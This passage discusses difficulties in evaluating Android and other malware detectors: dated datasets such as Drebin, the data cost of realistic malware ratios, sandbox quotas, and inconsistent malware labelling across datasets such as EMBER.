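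Old datasets make it easier to compare a new detector with earlier ones. *Efficient feature ranked hybrid framework for android Iot malware detection* reports 98.78% accuracy in cross-validation on the Drebin dataset, whose apps are from 2010 to 2012. Readers can compare this figure with many earlier results on the same apps, but it is little help in predicting how the detector would handle current malware.

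Realistic tests also require more data. Chow and colleagues' sample with a realistic ratio of malicious to benign apps was more than four times as large as their sample without one, even though both had the same number of malicious apps, so there was far more to download and process. Services that analyse apps may also set limits. In *Don't Trust Us*, sandbox quotas restricted one part of the evaluation to 50 samples per class. Muzaffar and colleagues add that researchers often used outdated versions of Android because they had no current software for extracting features.

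Outside Android, researchers may not have the information they need. Chow and colleagues consider Android the only field with large public collections of timestamped malware and goodware. Kan and colleagues had difficulty defining a realistic share of malware for Windows programs and PDF files, partly because datasets differ in what they count as malware. EMBER, for instance, counts a file as malware only if at least 40 antivirus engines detect it. Even for Android, Chow and colleagues kept the 10% malware ratio from 2019 because they had no better source, although they suspect it is out of date. They think finding the true figure would require help from companies that see what reaches users' devices.
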